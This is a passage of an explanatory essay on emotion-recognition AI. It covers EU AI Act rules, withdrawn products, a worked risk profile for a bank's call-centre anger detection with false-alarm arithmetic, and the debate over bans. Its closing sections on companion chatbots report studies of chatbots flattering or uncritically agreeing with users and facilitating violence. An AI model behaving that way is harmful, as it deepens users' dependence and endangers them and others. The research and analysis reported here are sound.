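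Outside work and education, emotion recognition from biometric data is high-risk. The duties on risk management and data will apply from 2 December 2027. National Law Review notes that the duty to inform people was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026. A deployer must tell people about the system by the time they are first exposed to it. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* gives the examples of a wearable device that infers mood and a game that captures players' expressions. For the 16 months between these dates, a shop that reads its customers' moods must tell them about the system but doesn't have to meet the Act's risk management requirements, although data protection law still applies.

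### Products that companies withdrew

Some companies gave up affect recognition before any such law applied. HireVue, which sells video interview software, stopped analysing applicants' faces in 2021. ManageEngine (2025), a software vendor, links this to a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission alleging that the product disadvantaged minority candidates by favouring certain expressions, tones of voice and ways of speaking. The order of events doesn't prove that the complaint caused the decision, and a vendor's article is weak evidence of a competitor's motives.

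Microsoft's reasons are better documented. In 2022 it published an internal framework, the Responsible AI Standard, and withdrew facial analysis features that inferred emotional states, gender, age and other attributes. ChannelNews' *Microsoft Ditches Emotion-Reading AI, Citing Public Responsibility* attributes the withdrawal mainly to the risk of stereotyping. Microsoft also withdrew smile detection, going further than its own researchers, who a year earlier had recommended reporting visible expressions.

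Microsoft's is one of the few public cases in which a company removed a product as part of adopting a risk framework. Microsoft could afford to do this because, unlike Clearview AI, it sells many other things.

### A call centre that scores voices for anger

Budapest Bank used software to analyse keywords and speakers' emotions in calls at its call centre, which had nearly 180 employees. According to Chambers and Partners' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics*, the software stored its results with the recordings for up to 45 days, ranked the calls and recommended which customers to ring back. The bank used it to prevent complaints and to rate employees' work. In 2022 the Hungarian data protection authority found that the bank had breached data protection law in its treatment of both customers and employees, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions.

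A hypothetical EU bank wants a similar system. The profile below follows the AI RMF and adds the guidance on emotions where useful.

**Govern.** The bank states in writing that it will use the system only to find angry customers and call them back within a day. Any other use of the scores needs new approval. The bank gives the head of customer service the authority to switch the system off. It also appoints what Ong calls a consumer advocate, an employee who argues from the caller's point of view and can ask managers whether callers agreed to a proposed use. The contract requires the developer to prove that the system works on the bank's callers, on telephone lines and in their languages and accents.

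**Map.** *Documenting use cases in the affective computing domain using Unified Modeling Language* (Hupont and Gómez, 2022) offers a template for this stage. It has fields for the system's intended purpose, its users, the people it analyses, the setting, the inputs and outputs, and foreseeable misuses. One example in the paper is a seemingly harmless camera that takes a picture only when everyone is smiling. At a Beijing office, however, workers had to smile at an AI camera to open the door, change the temperature or print a document. Such a use would be listed in the template as a misuse, though listing it wouldn't physically prevent a buyer from doing it.

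The bank fills in the template twice, because each recording contains two voices.

| | Customer's voice | Employee's voice |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Ring back angry customers | Find employees who sound angry |
| User of the score | Callback team | Line manager |
| Freedom to refuse | Real, if the bank offers an unscored line | Slight, because the manager influences pay |
| Cost of a false alarm | An unnecessary phone call | A mark against the employee |
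| Foreseeable misuse | Using customers' anger to rate employees | Using scores to choose whom to dismiss |
| AI Act | High-risk, with a duty to inform | Banned |

The law treats the two columns differently, even though the software and the sound of anger may be identical in both. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists both cases among the Commission's examples. A call centre may not use voice recognition to track its employees' emotions, but the ban does not cover tracking its customers' emotions. The bank therefore drops the employee use without testing it.

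The bank must also keep software meant for customers' emotions from being used on employees. Where such a system could pick up employees too, the Commission expects safeguards and no tracking of employees. The bank can record the two sides of each call on separate channels and send only the customer's to the software. It also forbids managers to see customers' scores broken down by employee. Otherwise a manager could rate employees by how angry their callers were, and those who handle the hardest complaints would look worst. The Act's ban on inferring emotions in the workplace might not cover such ratings, because the system would be inferring customers' emotions, but the Act separately treats software that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk.

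**Measure.** The bank tests the system on 10,000 calls from each of two accent groups. In both groups, 5% of callers are angry and the system catches 90% of them. It wrongly flags 15% of the calm callers in the first group and 25% in the second.

| | First accent group | Second accent group |
|---|---|---|
| Angry callers | 500 | 500 |
| Angry callers flagged | 450 | 450 |
| Calm callers flagged | 1,425 | 2,375 |
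| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 16% |

The developer could truthfully advertise that the system catches nine in ten angry callers, whatever their accent. But, as with the applicants who scowled while concentrating, most of its flags are wrong because so few callers are angry. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 5%.

These errors would do more damage if the bank scored its employees. Suppose two employees each take 1,000 calls a month and are never angry. If the software made the same errors on their voices, it would flag the one with the first accent about 150 times a month and the other about 250 times. A manager who assumed the errors cancelled out would conclude that the second employee was much angrier.

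All of these figures depend on knowing which callers were angry, so the bank asks a sample of callers how they felt and has listeners who share their accent label the same calls. A ready-made dataset isn't enough. The *Use case guidelines* from Hume AI, which sells such models, warn that anger sounds different on a football field than on a customer service call.

The test also has to be large. Only about 20 of 400 calls would be angry, and if the system detected 18 of those, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 70% to 97%.

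Finally, the bank checks whether the callbacks help. It rings back a random half of the flagged callers and compares later complaints between the two halves. On another set of calls, it rings back anyone who has phoned three times in a week, a simple rule that requires no voice analysis. If this rule prevents as many complaints, the bank has no good reason to keep the system.

**Manage.** During Map, the bank decided that at least half of the flags must be right in each accent group. The system falls short of that in both groups, so the bank has to fix, restrict or abandon it.

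A fix is reasonable when the cause is known and a new test can confirm the repair. With a stricter cut-off, the system might catch 60% of angry callers and wrongly flag 3% of calm ones in the first group. Then 51% of its flags would be right, but it would miss 200 angry callers instead of 50. If the false alarm rate in the second group fell only to 5%, 39% of flags there would be right, and the developer would need more recordings of that accent. The bank should set a deadline for the fix, because a developer can always promise a better next version.

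Restricting the system's use makes sense when it is too inaccurate for decisions about individuals but still useful for something less consequential. The bank could delete individual scores and keep only the weekly share of flagged calls. Suppose the second group makes a fifth of the calls. With the original cut-off, the system would flag about 21% of calls in a normal week, and about 24% if the share of angry callers doubled. But it would also flag about 24% if callers were no angrier but the second group's share of calls rose to 60%. The weekly figure is useful only while the mix of callers stays stable, and the bank would need to know callers' accents to check that.

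The bank should abandon the system if the law bans this use, if it can't obtain labels good enough to test the score, if the error rate for any group is still too high at the deadline, or if a simpler method works as well. It should also stop if managers keep finding ways to use the scores on employees, because the bank's controls would be failing even if the software worked perfectly.

### Manage the risk or refuse the use

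At a major AI conference in February 2020, one invited speaker cited affect recognition as a potentially world-destroying application because dictatorships could use it to monitor people's inner lives. Another called it crucial to building safe AI. Ong, who describes both talks, notes that neither speaker studied affect recognition. Researchers who do study it also disagree, but less sharply.

Mohammad makes the best case for managing the risk. He argues that machines that deal with people need some ability to recognise emotions, or they will respond in offensive and unempathetic ways. People also misread one another, and they cope. He accepts that such systems will do some harm and wants high standards, partly because one machine can affect far more people than one person can. On this view, a score's validity depends on its use, so a score that is worthless for rejecting an applicant may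 be good enough for deciding who gets a courtesy call.

Others want to rule out whole categories of use. In 2019 the AI Now Institute, a research group, called for a ban on emotion recognition in "decisions that impact people's lives and access to opportunities". The EU's two data protection bodies went further in 2021 and recommended banning AI that infers emotions, except for specified purposes such as health and research. ECNL's *Give a smile, get a smile!* (2021), an account of a workshop the civil society group held with the UN human rights office, called the technology dangerous and a severe threat to human rights.

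Their case combines two arguments, and better technology would weaken one and strengthen the other. The first is that the systems don't work, and on that ground alone, better evidence could one day justify lifting a ban. The second is that employers and governments shouldn't monitor feelings, a problem that greater accuracy makes worse. An employee might prefer that a manager have a useless anger detector rather than a perfect one, at least if the manager knew it was useless.

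The supporters of a ban have the better argument about validity where a score affects an individual's prospects. Most controls depend on the measurement being valid. If a system measures raised voices, consent, encryption and human review don't make it measure anger. NIST also treats validity as necessary for trustworthiness, but it lets the company decide whether its own system is valid.

A better rule would put the burden of proof on the company, which could not use such a score in decisions about individuals until someone independent had shown that it worked for that purpose and population. Ong proposes a public testing programme modelled on NIST's long-running tests of face recognition products. That would help, but emotion recognition is harder to test because nobody can establish whether a caller was angry as firmly as whether two photographs show the same person. For many uses the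 developer might never be able to supply the proof, in which case the rule would work much like a ban.

The EU's compromise is to ban affect recognition only in certain settings. This is easy to enforce, because an inspector only has to establish where a company uses the system, not how well it works. But it is also inconsistent, because the lawmakers doubted the science in general and objected to imbalances of power, yet they classified systems used by police and border guards as high-risk rather than including them in this ban, even though these officials have at least as much power over people as an employer does.

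### Typed words and companion chatbots

If the bank's customers type their complaints instead of phoning, the ban doesn't cover even the employees' emotions. The Commission's guidelines exclude emotions inferred from written text, because text isn't biometric data. An employer could use software to scan employees' chat messages for signs of anger without breaching Article 5(1)(f), although a system that used the results to evaluate employees would still be high-risk as an employment tool.

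It is hard to tell from outside whether a tool analyses voice or text. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center’s Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes a bank customer with a shaky voice whom the software labels "frustrated", but the label doesn't show whether the software relied on her words or her voice. A buyer should ask which one it uses, because a product that transcribes calls and scores only the words could probably avoid rules that apply to one that scores the voice. A false label harms an employee equally in either case.

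A chatbot can also affect emotions without labelling them. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "affective safety" for risks that exist because people have emotions, and distinguishes three kinds of harm. In self-alienation, a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than their own values. Bias includes treating one group's feelings as less legitimate, for example by wrongly identifying anger. Relational harm occurs when a system replaces or damages relationships between people, including those with friends and relatives who never used it.

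They emphasise that many of these harms build up over weeks. A chatbot that agrees once with a user's complaint about her sister may do no harm. If it agrees every evening for three months, she may stop trying to settle the quarrel. Each reply could still pass a safety test that examines single answers. Training can encourage this pattern, since people who rate replies one at a time tend to prefer warmth and agreement.

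The cited evidence is alarming but uneven. In an analysis of more than 391,000 messages, chatbots flattered or uncritically agreed with users in over 70% of their replies. They facilitated violence in a third of the conversations in which users expressed violent thoughts. But the messages came from users who had already suffered bad outcomes, so the figures don't describe ordinary use. Other studies found that language models affirm users about 50% more often than people do, and that users of companion apps felt closer to their AI than to their best human friend.

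Some users of the companion app Replika grieved when a policy change altered their chatbot's behaviour. This complicates Manage 2.4, because switching off a companion can itself hurt the people who depend on it. Before the service attracts users, its provider needs a plan for ending it. IEEE 7014 already covers decommissioning, and MyStandards' *Standard IEEE 7014.1-2026* (2026) describes an extension with recommended practices for general-purpose AI marketed as companions, assistants or empathic partners.

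Ifländer and colleagues find that laws on emotional harm from chatbots are mostly narrow. California and New York passed laws in 2025 specifically on companion chatbots. China's 2026 interim measures on human-like AI services go furthest. They prohibit several practices and require providers to set emotional boundaries and prevent overdependence and the replacement of social contact. The EU AI Act has no equivalent rule, although its ban on harmful manipulation could cover extreme cases.

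The Chinese, Californian and EU rules all require companies to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Ifländer and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because knowing this doesn't necessarily change how users feel, and some still believe a chatbot is human after being told otherwise. They conclude that companies would have to prevent emotional attachment from forming. This evidence doesn't justify that conclusion, because some lonely people may benefit from an attachment, and the paper doesn't weigh those benefits against the harms.

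Their definition is also hard to measure. It counts an effect as harmful whether or not the person recognises it as harm, and they acknowledge that users' own reports can't settle whether it is harmful. "Self-alienation" therefore needs the same checks of construct validity as "anger". Until researchers can measure it, a company could start with simpler outcomes. It could randomly give some new users a version that agrees less readily, then compare the two groups after three months on how often they see friends, how lonely they feel and whether they can go a week without the app.
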